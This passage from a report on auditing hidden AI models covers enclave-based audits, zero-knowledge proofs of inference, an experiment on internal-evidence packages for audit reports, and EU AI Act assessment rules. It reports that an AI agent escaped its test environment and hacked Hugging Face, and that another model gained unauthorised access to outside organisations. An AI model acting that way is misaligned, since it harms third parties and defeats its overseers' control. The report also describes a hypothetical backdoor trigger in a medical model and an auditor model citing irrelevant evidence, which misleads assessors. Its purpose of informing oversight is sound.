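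An event that nobody recorded is harder still to find, because there is nothing to verify. Brömme proposes measuring coverage against an independent expectation:

C = M / N

N is the number of events that should have left a record, and M is the number that did. Suppose a mailing firm sent 12,000 of the lender's decision letters in October, and the log contains valid records for 11,640 of those decisions. Coverage is 97%, and the assessor can ask about the missing 360. If the lender had calculated N from its own log, the missing decisions would have been left out of both numbers and coverage would have been 100%. Even 100% coverage of the mailing firm's count would not rule out missing records for decisions that generated no letter.

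*A2A-ForensicTrace* (Alshammari, Assiri and Bahsi, 2026) describes a related system with the same limit and tests its offline verifier on 120 agent runs with a planted problem and 120 matched runs without one. The verifier found every problem and raised no false alarms. However, the researchers wrote its rules for the same six kinds of problem that they planted, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would detect unfamiliar ones. The guarantee also does not cover anything left out before the software captured the records. Usefully, the verifier can return "inconclusive" when the records are intact but incomplete. Assessors should also distinguish missing evidence from altered evidence, because the two call for different responses.

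### Running the test inside secure hardware

Signed records describe tests that somebody has already run. To run new tests on a hidden model, an assessor usually has to send queries to the developer's servers and trust that the servers are running the right model. Secure hardware can reduce the need for that trust.

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a section of a computer that the hardware isolates and encrypts so that even the machine's owner should be unable to read or change what happens inside. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) use an enclave to keep the developer's weights secret from the assessor and the assessor's test questions secret from the developer.

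The audit has three steps:

1. The enclave starts from a public software image and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs an attestation, a statement of which software is running and which key belongs to it. Both sides check this before they send anything.
2. The developer encrypts the model and the assessor encrypts the test code and questions, so that only the enclave can open them.
3. The enclave runs the test and releases one overall result. A new attestation ties that result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, and goes into a public log.

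The assessor learns the score and which model file produced it, without seeing the file. In principle the test code could also examine the model's activations, since it runs next to the model. But releasing a single result suits a fixed test better than an open-ended investigation like the auditing games, in which each finding led to the next question.

Schnabl and colleagues tried the method on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a similar processor without one, and $0.12 on a graphics processor (GPU). The enclave was about twice as expensive as the processor without one and about 48 times as expensive as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times is the cost of the processor without an enclave relative to the GPU. Speed was a bigger handicap than cost, because the enclave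 processed 1.84 tokens per second and would take 15 hours to process 100,000 tokens, against about 8 minutes on the GPU.

Most of the extra cost came from running a language model without a GPU. Some newer GPUs have secure modes, and Schnabl and colleagues estimate that a production version using them might cost as little as five times the normal amount. When the paper was written, these modes did not work across several GPUs, which ruled out the largest models.

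The prototype also had to compress the model to fit in the enclave's memory. An attestation can prove that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. The compressed model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full model, although the two tests also differed in other settings. If the lender will use the full model with applicants, the assessor needs a test of the full model.

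Everyone has to trust the hardware manufacturer, here Amazon. Researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves, for example by inferring secrets from side effects of the computation. The parties could repeat the audit on hardware from different manufacturers, so a reader can choose which attestation to believe. Repeating the audit makes a false result harder to produce but a leak more likely, because a single broken enclave can expose both the model and the questions.

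### Proving a result without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof does not rely on the hardware manufacturer. The developer runs the computation on its own machines and produces mathematical evidence that it did so correctly, while keeping the weights secret.

The developer first publishes a commitment to the model. Like a hash, it fixes the weights so that the developer cannot change them later, and it includes a random value so that nobody can work out the weights from it. The developer then writes the model's computation as a large set of equations between whole numbers. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain how a neural network's matrix multiplications, which make up most of the computation, become sums of products, and how tables of permitted input and output values handle the operations that are not simple arithmetic.

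Checking every equation would take as long as running the model. In a common method called sumcheck, the checker instead sends random numbers as challenges, and each round halves the number of terms left to sum, so a sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds. A developer that starts with a false total has to keep giving consistent answers to challenges it could not predict, and its chance of succeeding is negligible. In practice a hash function generates the challenges, so the developer can produce the proof alone and anyone can check it offline later.

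*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to whole audits. The developer commits to the training data and the weights, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. An outsider can then propose any calculation on the data and model, and the developer returns the answer with a proof.

The models were small image classifiers and a film recommender. Checking a set of about 1,000 flower photographs for copies of a copyright holder's work cost $108. An audit that trained the recommender twice to see how a change would affect its suggestions cost $8,456. Each proof took about 10 milliseconds to check. The method reveals the model's architecture and does not protect against someone who manipulates the training data before the developer commits to it.

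Proofs of training still take a lot of computation for language models. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves how well a committed model performs on inputs that the auditor chooses, instead of proving the training steps, so the computation needed doesn't depend on how long the developer trained the model.

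Proofs of a model's answers have advanced much faster, and by November 2026 they covered models that companies use. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a new system and compares it with Anthropic's FlashProve. The table also includes zkLLM, an influential system from 2024. The times come from different hardware and cover different computations, so they are more useful for judging roughly how much time is needed than for ranking the systems.

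| System | Largest model reported | Time to prove | Hardware | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | One A100 GPU | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT (October 2026) | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens, for the operations it covers | One A100 GPU | Yes |
| Sable (November 2026) | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | No |
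| FlashProve (2026) | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | One H100 GPU | Yes |

Committing to the weights takes extra time, but the developer does it only once per model. For *zkLLMPoT* it took a little over two minutes per billion parameters, or about half an hour for the largest model.

*Beyond Training* (2026), a September review of ways to govern AI systems in use, found no such product at the four vendors it studied and judged that the cost ruled out commercial use for frontier models. That is still mostly true of proving every answer, since Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to compute it. But an audit needs far fewer proofs. At Sable's price of 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, proving 3,000 test queries of that length would cost $192 and occupy one GPU for just over three days. The proofs would fill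 more than 400 gigabytes, which is awkward for a portable bundle but manageable for an auditor.

Sable does not hide the weights, so it suits models whose weights are already public. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would be enough to leak a closed model. FlashProve keeps the weights hidden and its proofs are much smaller, at about 19 megabytes, but by default each proof confirms only the next token after a passage of text. FlashProve also does not check the random choices a model makes when it writes an answer.

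Both systems prove the calculations of a version of the model that uses whole numbers, because ordinary AI arithmetic gives slightly different results on different hardware. On one set of texts, Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. If a developer proves the whole-number version but serves the original, the proof covers a different model from the one users get. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to prove the answers of a normal commercial service without changing how it runs the model. One test on a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time, and Song has not yet completed the argument that this version hides the weights.

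A faster alternative provides less certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) has the developer put every intermediate number of a computation into a Merkle tree and reveal only those on one path through the network. On a model with 7 billion parameters, committing to the numbers took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM's proof took 388 seconds. But the check could miss a false number elsewhere in the network, and every check reveals some of the weights.

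With a full zero-knowledge proof, the assessor relies on the cryptography and on the software that checks the proof. FlashProve's method has a security proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, but the programs that carry it out have only been tested. The developer has to see the test questions because it runs the computation. The assessor should therefore get the commitment before sending the questions, and shouldn't reuse them on a later model, because the developer could have trained that model on them.

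### Whether the tested model is the one in use

If the lender's model passes a fairness test in an enclave or with a zero-knowledge proof, the result applies only to the model file that was tested. The lender could use a different model for real applicants.

Schnabl and colleagues close this gap by running the live service in an enclave too. When the lender loads a model, the enclave compares the model's hash with the one in the public audit log and stops if they differ. Each answer then comes with an attestation that links the model, the input, the answer and the audit result. If the lender runs its live service on ordinary servers, the audit doesn't link the answers to the audited model.

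With zero-knowledge proofs, the assessor checks that the proof of the test and the proofs of live decisions contain the same commitment. This check is needed because the lender could commit to a fair model that it never uses. If a model's weights are published, anyone can recompute Sable's commitment from them and confirm which model it covers, but for a hidden model the assessor has only the match between the proofs.

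A lender wouldn't need to prove every decision. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends zero-knowledge audits for occasional checks that must rest on cryptography alone, and enclaves when the parties trust the hardware. Credit scoring suits occasional checks because the models are usually small and give the same score for the same application. The assessor could collect 300 decision letters at random from applicants and ask the lender to prove that the committed model produced each decision. If all 300 proofs were valid, the 3/n rule would put the share of decisions made by any other model below about 1%.

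The letters have to come from the applicants, since a lender that chose them could pick only letters about decisions the audited model made. The assessor should also compare the details in each proof with what the applicant submitted. A proof might show that the model refuses someone with an income of €18,000 when the applicant reported €28,000.

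## White-box evidence packages and how assessors use them

Evidence from inside a model helps an assessor only if the assessor connects it to the right claim. In July 2026, Seunghyun Yoo of the Governance and Responsible AI Lab presented *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, an experiment on this step. A language model wrote 600 audit reports, and Yoo varied only the evidence supplied with each task.

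The auditor model, Qwen 2.5 7B, interpreted 60 policy passages from AGORA, a collection of documents on AI governance. It wrote one report on each passage under each of ten evidence conditions. For each report, it had to identify the issues and duties in the passage, quote the words behind each finding and cite any evidence entries it used. Its instructions described the passage as the primary source of truth and the evidence entries as hypotheses or pointers, to be cited only if they directly supported a finding.

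The internal evidence came from a second model, Gemma 2 2B. Yoo fed it the same passages and recorded its internal activity. The evidence therefore showed how Gemma processed a passage, but the report had to explain what the passage required.

### Four kinds of internal evidence

The first kind came from a sparse autoencoder, the tool that breaks activations down into features. It approximates the activations x at one point in the text as a sum:

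x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each d is a feature direction that may correspond to a concept, and each z measures how strongly that feature is active. Most z values are zero, which keeps the list of active features short enough to read. An entry in the package gave a feature's label, its strength and the part of the passage that activated it most. Software proposed the labels, and people revised many of them.

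A language model normally predicts the next word only from its last layer. A logit lens reading applies that same prediction step to an earlier layer. Yoo did this at four of Gemma's 26 layers and listed the five highest-scoring words at each. These words show what the computation was tending toward at that layer, though Gemma might never have predicted any of them.

For the steering results, Yoo subtracted Gemma's activations on neutral background text from its activations on prompts about duties and risk controls. Adding the difference to the activations for a passage pushes the model towards duties and risk controls. The package recorded how much Gemma's next-word predictions changed.

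Activation descriptions are sentences about what a set of activations might mean. Yoo produced them from the sparse autoencoder labels, so agreement between the descriptions and the labels is not independent confirmation of either.

The surface evidence used for comparison was much simpler. Software picked up to five sentences from the passage, choosing those with the most words such as "risk", "compliance" and "provider".

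### More citations, weaker grounding

Five reviewers shared the checking. They wrote a brief on each passage without seeing the reports, then used it to score the reports from the four main conditions on a scale of 1 to 5. Grounding measures whether the main claims rest on specific words in the passage, and usefulness measures whether the report would help an auditor notice the issue. A high misuse score means the report read too much into internal evidence, cited too much of it or relied on irrelevant entries.

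| Evidence supplied with the passage | Correctness | Grounding | Usefulness | Misuse (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface evidence | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| All four kinds of internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Hybrid: surface and internal evidence | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Shuffled: internal evidence from another case | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Replacing the surface evidence with the combined internal evidence raised citations per report from 3.87 to 10.13. Correctness barely changed, but grounding fell in 53 of the 60 cases and rose in none. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the evidence standard for audits of US public companies, covers this situation. Under it, evidence must be both relevant and reliable, and more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality.

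Grounding can suffer when the auditor model has only internal evidence, as two articles of China's rules on recommendation algorithms show. One requires officials to keep what they learn during inspections confidential, and the other lets people file complaints that departments must handle promptly. The model found both articles when it had surface evidence, but concentrated on confidentiality when it had only internal evidence. The hybrid report covered both and was the only one of the four to score 5 for grounding.

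Across all the passages, the hybrid package raised usefulness from 4.68 to 4.92, and the number of reports scoring 5 rose from 41 to 55. Misuse also rose in every case, but that was almost inevitable because the surface reports had no internal evidence to misuse and all scored 1. Misuse was lower with the hybrid package than with internal evidence alone, which is a more informative comparison.

The reviewers' scores are too rough to support fine distinctions. On 20 of the passages, two reviewers scored the same reports and gave identical correctness scores only 48% of the time. Their weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.25 for correctness, 0.46 for usefulness and 0.50 for grounding. The scores may also not be independent, since the surface reports received 19 fours and 41 fives for both correctness and usefulness. The large fall in grounding is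 therefore much better established than the small rise in usefulness.

The auditor model tended to cite evidence that was easy to read. It cited 93.2% of the sparse autoencoder entries in the combined packages, 33.9% of the logit lens entries and about 3% of the other two kinds. The 93.2% is less striking given that it represents 68 citations, which implies only about 73 entries, or little more than one per package. Readable labels may also have caused problems. In a smaller review of 20 passages, reports based on unrevised labels, without the surrounding notes and caveats, scored 1.25 for grounding, compared with 3.15 for reports based on the fuller entries.

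Yoo also tested whether information at particular places in Gemma affected its answers. Gemma answered two-option questions about who held a duty or how binding a rule was. Yoo altered each prompt to weaken the right answer, then copied activations from the original prompt into the altered one at a single place. The effect is

R = (m_patched − m_altered) / (m_original − m_altered)

where m is the model's preference for the right answer. If R is 1, the copied activations restored the whole preference, and if R is 0 they did nothing. For questions about how binding a rule was, R averaged 0.20 at layer 7 and 0.14 at layer 8, both at the end of the prompt. These effects failed the test when Yoo reworded the prompt, and no place passed for questions about who held a duty. With six pairs of prompts per type of question, the estimates are imprecise. They still give no support for treating a broad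 label such as "transparency" as an explanation of what Gemma did.

### Internal evidence from the wrong case

In the shuffled control, the auditor model received the correct passage with the combined internal evidence from a different passage. The entries had the usual format, and the model was not told about the switch. It cited them almost as often as when they matched the passage, at 9.65 per report. It cited 95.9% of the sparse autoencoder entries, slightly more than with matching evidence.

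Of the 60 shuffled reports, 39 scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse. Every shuffled report scored 5 for misuse, so these 39 are just the reports that were mostly right about the passage. Only 3 of them contained a warning that their evidence was weak. Someone who compared such a report with the passage would find it sound and could easily accept the irrelevant citations too.

Automatic citation checks would not help, because every cited entry existed in the package the model received. The reviewer has to open the evidence to see that it does not support the claim, as with a wrong "supports" link in an agent's trace.

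The irrelevant evidence also seems to have made the reports' conclusions less accurate. Correctness fell by about one point compared with both the surface reports and those with the right internal evidence. One shuffled report on the EU's AI Act missed part of a rule that systems profiling people always count as high-risk. Part of the fall could come from reviewers marking conclusions more severely after noticing a report's absurd citations.

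### How far the result carries

A 7-billion-parameter model is a weak auditor, and small models are known to be distractible. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studied five small open models, including the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B. Putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" reduced a model's support for "Berlin". Attention heads carry information between parts of the text, and blocking about ten of them from reading the irrelevant words recovered an average of 57% of the lost accuracy. Some of the problem may therefore be fixable without a larger model.

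Larger models also cite sources that don't support their claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on web research. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim only 39–77% of the time. As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4. Newer models may do better, and web research is a different task from auditing.

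The quality of the internal evidence is also in doubt. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, the model Yoo used, with some parts fixed at or near random values. The features of these autoencoders scored 0.87 on a standard measure of interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. A feature can therefore have a convincing label without reflecting anything the model has learned. Natural-language descriptions have a similar weakness. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) compared a model that described another copy's activations with one that saw only the original text. On average, the model that saw only the text answered questions just as well. Yoo did not measure how noisy the tools were, so the experiment cannot show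 whether the evidence was poor or was used poorly.

Internal evidence could add little in this task because the passage already contained the answer, and the surface reports scored 4.68 out of 5 for correctness without any input from Gemma. An auditor looking for a hidden objective has no such passage to read. The experiment is a fair test of whether internal evidence can distract an auditor, but it provides little information about how much that evidence can reveal.

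The hybrid packages could also have been more useful because they contained more material, rather than because of the internal evidence itself. They averaged 22.97 entries, compared with 3.27 for surface evidence alone and 19.70 for internal evidence alone. Yoo proposes two further tests, one that caps the size of the hybrid package and one that combines surface evidence with shuffled internal evidence. If the shuffled version were equally useful, the content of the internal evidence would not have mattered.

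Yoo did not test whether human assessors would be fooled, but a study by Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, gives some reason for concern. In it, 71 students looked for failures in a shopping assistant, using AI tools that flagged problems and drafted reports. The students submitted 150 of 160 drafts unchanged. They were mostly beginners and had 12 minutes to work, so professional auditors might check more carefully.

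How readers respond to citations seems to depend on who they are. In *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), members of the public compared AI answers, and irrelevant citations were associated with a preference for an answer almost as strongly as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285). The researchers who compared answers in *SciArena* (2025) knew the subject and could open the sources, and they preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 of these researchers' comparisons and found that more citations slightly reduced an answer's chance of winning, while a wider range of sources slightly raised it. These results are all correlations, but they suggest that an assessor needs both subject knowledge and access to the sources to avoid being swayed by a long list of citations.

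### What this suggests for the design of packages

The suggestions below are inferences from these studies, and Yoo's experiment did not test them.

A package should let software check that each entry belongs to the case. The sparse autoencoder entries already recorded the words that activated each feature, so a text search could have shown that many of the shuffled entries came from another passage. This check would not have prevented the loss of grounding with the combined evidence, which did belong to the case. To prevent that, the assessor could ask whether a different reading of the activations would change the finding. No reading of Gemma's activations could change what a Chinese regulation requires of inspectors, so the report should not have included those entries.

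Assessors who use an AI model to draft reports could test whether it cites relevant evidence by adding irrelevant entries, or decoys, in a trial run. Suppose a package has 20 genuine entries and 5 decoys, and the model cites 10 entries. If it chose at random, it would avoid all the decoys only about 6% of the time. Avoiding them all in several trials would therefore be good evidence that the model can tell genuine entries from decoys. The decoys should resemble the genuine entries, for example by coming from similar passages, because obviously unrelated ones make the test too easy. Assessors should also leave decoys out of the final run, where they may damage the conclusions and would put false entries in the record.

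Limits on volume are harder to set. In Yoo's data, larger packages were associated with more misuse (a rank correlation of 0.455) but not with more usefulness (−0.029). The correlation with misuse arises partly because the smallest packages contained no internal evidence to misuse. Sheshadri and colleagues found in AuditBench that raw output from internal tools was too long and noisy for their AI auditor to use without several stages of filtering. The developer should hand over everything, so that it can't filter out damaging entries, and the assessor should limit what goes into each draft, starting with the passages or test results that bear directly on the claim.

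## European law, which puts documents before access to the model

In most of the cases so far, the developer decided how much an outside assessor could see, but the law will decide this for some AI systems sold in the European Union. The *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) lists high-risk uses of AI and requires the developer of a system with such a use to show, through a conformity assessment, that it complies before putting it on the market. *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025) lists the requirements: risk management, data quality, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for the organisations that use the system, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

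### Who needs an outside assessor

Most developers of high-risk systems may assess their own systems. The others need a notified body, a testing organisation that a national authority has approved. The Act's Annex III names eight areas of high-risk use, and *Article 43*, in the European Commission's official online text, prescribes self-assessment for seven of them. Credit scoring is in one of the seven, so the lender from the earlier sections would assess its own model, and no outsider would have to sign the result. The lender would check its quality management system, compare its technical file with the requirements, and confirm that it had built the model as the file describes.

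The eighth area is biometrics, such as identifying people from their faces at a distance or inferring their emotions. A biometrics developer may assess its own system only if it has fully applied the official technical standards or substitute specifications from the Commission. The standards are late, and if neither they nor the specifications exist when the rules take effect, every biometrics developer will need a notified body. A public supervisor does the notified body's job if the system will be used by the police, immigration or asylum authorities, or an EU institution.

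The rules for a regulated product, such as a medical device, also apply to AI that is a safety component of it, and they often require assessment by a notified body. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarified in July 2026 that adding AI does not by itself remove a manufacturer's right to self-assess. But to self-assess, the manufacturer must have applied standards that also cover the AI requirements.

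The Omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which would otherwise have started in August 2026 and August 2027.

| System | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, standards fully applied | The developer or a notified body, as the developer chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, standards missing or only partly applied | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
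| The other seven areas, including credit, hiring and education | The developer | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own rules require | 2 August 2028 |

Systems on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Cooley, a law firm, points out that the exemption covers a type and model of system, so the developer can keep selling new units of an old design. A lender with a doubtful model therefore has a reason to launch it in November 2027 instead of January 2028.

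Outsiders can still examine a system after self-assessment. The lender's financial supervisor can demand the technical file and the datasets, and also the source code if these and its own tests prove insufficient. Under the Omnibus, a public body that enforces equality law can get the documentation through the supervisor, in machine-readable form. The Commission can also extend outside assessment to the other seven areas, but it has to consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

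### The technical file and the logs

Every conformity assessment starts from a technical file, and Annex IV of the Act sets out its minimum contents. The file describes the system's purpose, versions and design, including what the developer optimised for and which trade-offs it made. It covers where the training data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and cleaned it. It must identify any pre-trained components from other companies. It must also include the system's accuracy for specific groups of people, its known risks, the arrangements for human oversight and the plan for monitoring the system in use.

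The test evidence is probably the most valuable item for an assessor. Annex IV requires the test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. Because it requires all the reports, filing only the best of several results is unlawful, but the assessor would still have to find out that the other tests took place.

The annex does not require a link from each requirement to its evidence, which a conformance matrix adds. Smaller companies can also give the information on a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up and notified bodies must accept. The form saves these companies work but may leave their assessors with more questions.

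Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after the sale. For remote biometric identification, the Act specifies that the log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result.

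Article 19 requires the developer to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The developer must keep the technical file for ten years. An assessor who visits once a year could therefore find a complete file but only half a year of logs. A bank keeps its logs under the rules for financial records instead, so the lender's assessor may have more logs to examine. Neither article requires tamper-evident logs, so an assessor who doubts the developer would want the hashes and outside witnesses described earlier.

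### From the file to the trained model

A notified body works through the European Commission's *Annex VII*, which puts the different kinds of access in order.

| Stage | What the notified body can get | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | The technical file and the documentation of the quality management system | None |
| Data | Full access to the training, validation and testing data, by remote connection if appropriate | Relevant, and limited to what the task requires |
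| Tests | More evidence or further tests from the developer; the body's own tests if the developer's do not satisfy it | Needed for a proper assessment |
| Model | The training and trained models, including the relevant parameters | Necessary, on a reasoned request, "after all other reasonable means to verify conformity have been exhausted" and have proven insufficient |

Access to the model is also subject to EU law on intellectual property and trade secrets. The annex separately gives the notified body access to the premises where the developer designs and tests the system, and requires periodic audits of the quality management system. The Omnibus extended these two rules to AI in regulated products, which was subject only to the rules on data, tests and the model under the original Act.

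A notified body can get the datasets at the second stage, without a reasoned request. This is surprisingly early, because the access scheme for frontier models described at the start puts even a breakdown of the datasets at its deepest level, AL3. The annex does not make clear whether a body that runs its own tests may have grey-box access to the scores behind each decision, or must first exhaust the alternatives.

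Suppose a company makes software that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays (all the figures here are invented). The company reports in its file that the software found 940 of 1,000 cases, or 94%. The notified body asks for the test images and finds that only 40 of the 1,000 came from portable machines. The software found 30 of these, or 75%. With so few images, the true rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 86%, so the body runs its own test on 400 more cases from portable machines. The software finds 312, or 78%. Without using the model's parameters, the body now has good evidence of a weakness that the overall figure did not show.

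The company also discloses in the file that it started from a downloaded pre-trained model. The Act requires protection against tampering with such components, and somebody could have altered this one to make the software report healthy lungs whenever an image contains a trigger, such as a small mark in the corner. A test on 3,000 ordinary scans would not reveal this, even if the software passed without a failure, because none of the scans would contain the mark. The company could supply a hash to confirm that it used the published model, but that model might already contain the trigger. A reasoned request has to explain why the documents and tests leave the question open, and the notified body can now do that without first finding a trigger.

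This worked because the file mentioned the download. If the company had left the download out, the body would have had much less to put in its request.

A notified body also has some power that does not depend on the fourth stage. It may certify only a system that conforms, so a developer that refuses to show the model risks getting no certificate. How much the body uses this power will depend partly on its independence, since the developer chooses and pays it. The developer must declare that it has not lodged the same application with another body, which at least stops it from trying several at once.

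### When a change calls for a new assessment

Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change that the developer did not foresee in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A system that continues to learn in use can change without a new assessment if the developer set out the changes in the original technical file.

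The lender from the earlier sections retrained its model in September and again in October. If its original file had described regular retraining on new loans, with limits on the results, an update within those limits would probably not count as substantial. Without such a plan, the lender would have to judge for itself whether the October model's lower ratio for young applicants affects compliance, because no notified body is involved. The developer of a system with an Annex VII certificate must instead tell the notified body about any change that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether to add a supplement to the certificate or require a new assessment.

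In practice, it is hard to tell when changes to an AI system make it a different system. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease changes the mix of patients, and the developer retrains the model overnight for about a month. The developer also adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation, while the hospital's own engineers make further changes that the developer does not oversee. Accuracy stays stable, so the developer insists that it is the same system. Many doctors disagree and want a full reassessment.

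Ferrario proposes that a system remains the same only while its function, its requirements and the degree to which it meets them stay the same. By this test, the new fairness constraints and explanations would make the hospital's system a new one unless the developer had planned for them. The proposal is conceptual, and nobody has tried it as a compliance procedure, but it gives an assessor something better to examine than accuracy alone, which had not changed in the hospital's system.

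The developer in the example has sold licences to twelve institutions, which raises a second difficulty. Ferrario argues that the Act has no criterion of its own for deciding when two copies are the same system. An assessor with a good evidence bundle from one hospital cannot assume that it describes the copies at the other eleven, especially if their engineers have made changes too. The assessor can compare hashes to detect that two copies differ, but cannot tell from the hashes whether the difference matters.

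A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the original developer's legal duties. The Omnibus strengthened the hospital's position by requiring the developer to provide, where relevant, the technical documentation, the known failure modes and targeted access for testing.

### General-purpose models and the power to demand access

No notified body examines general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, before release. Their developers have separate duties and can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show how they meet these duties. The Code is voluntary and, according to the Omnibus, following it does not create a presumption of compliance with the law.

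Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, developers of the most capable models should have qualified independent outsiders evaluate them, in addition to doing their own evaluation. A developer may skip the outside evaluation if the new model is as safe as one it has already assessed, or if the developer searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when judging the risk. After release, the developer should give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its written-out reasoning, and to a version with the fewest safeguards. The Code does not specify how deep this access should go, so the levels AL1 to AL3 remain a proposal.

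*Article 92* of the AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance when the information it has already requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Act's panel of scientific experts. The Commission may appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It must give its reasons and a deadline, and it can fine a developer that refuses.

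Article 92 also tends to put documents before access to the model, but less strictly than Annex VII. On the first ground, the AI Office must already have requested information and received too little. On the second, it does not have to exhaust other means first. The AI Office may discuss internal tests and safeguards with the developer beforehand, but it does not have to.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, detailed rules on the technical means of access and the choice of experts took effect on 10 August 2026. CMS, a law firm, reported that the draft would have let the Commission demand the model's weights and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. This would make clear that "other technical means" includes access to a model's internals.

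On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission asked about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could also evaluate models and, in extreme cases, restrict or recall them. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers this the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

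In October the Commission disclosed that it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, links the requests to two incidents. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The two companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers the incidents.

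All of these are requests for information, the step before an Article 92 evaluation. If the companies' formal answers are also insufficient, the first ground for demanding access to the models will be met.

The Omnibus gave the AI Office another way to examine AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Office can appoint outside auditors, enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff, and order the company to provide access to the system and explain it. A company that obstructs an inspection faces a penalty for each day of delay. The lender's financial supervisor still oversees its credit model.

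### Audits of large platforms

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must already pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one. The company must publish the report but may remove confidential information. If the opinion is not fully positive, the company has a month to explain how it will respond.

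Unlike a notified body, these auditors do not have to wait for access to the system's inner workings. Tlaie and Farrell say the audits include comprehensive access to source code and all relevant data. They argue that deep scrutiny of commercial software is feasible, citing this access and EU rules under which outside assessors often review the algorithms and training data in medical devices.

Access is legally feasible, but it does not settle what the auditor should compare the code with. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they create. A platform might decide that its recommendation system is safe enough for teenagers if no more than 1% of the videos it shows them promote extreme dieting. An auditor who adopts that threshold can check the 1% precisely and still give a positive opinion on a platform that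 harms many of its users. The auditor also needs to test the system with accounts that behave like teenagers, because reading the platform's policy and interviewing the staff who apply it would show only that a procedure exists.

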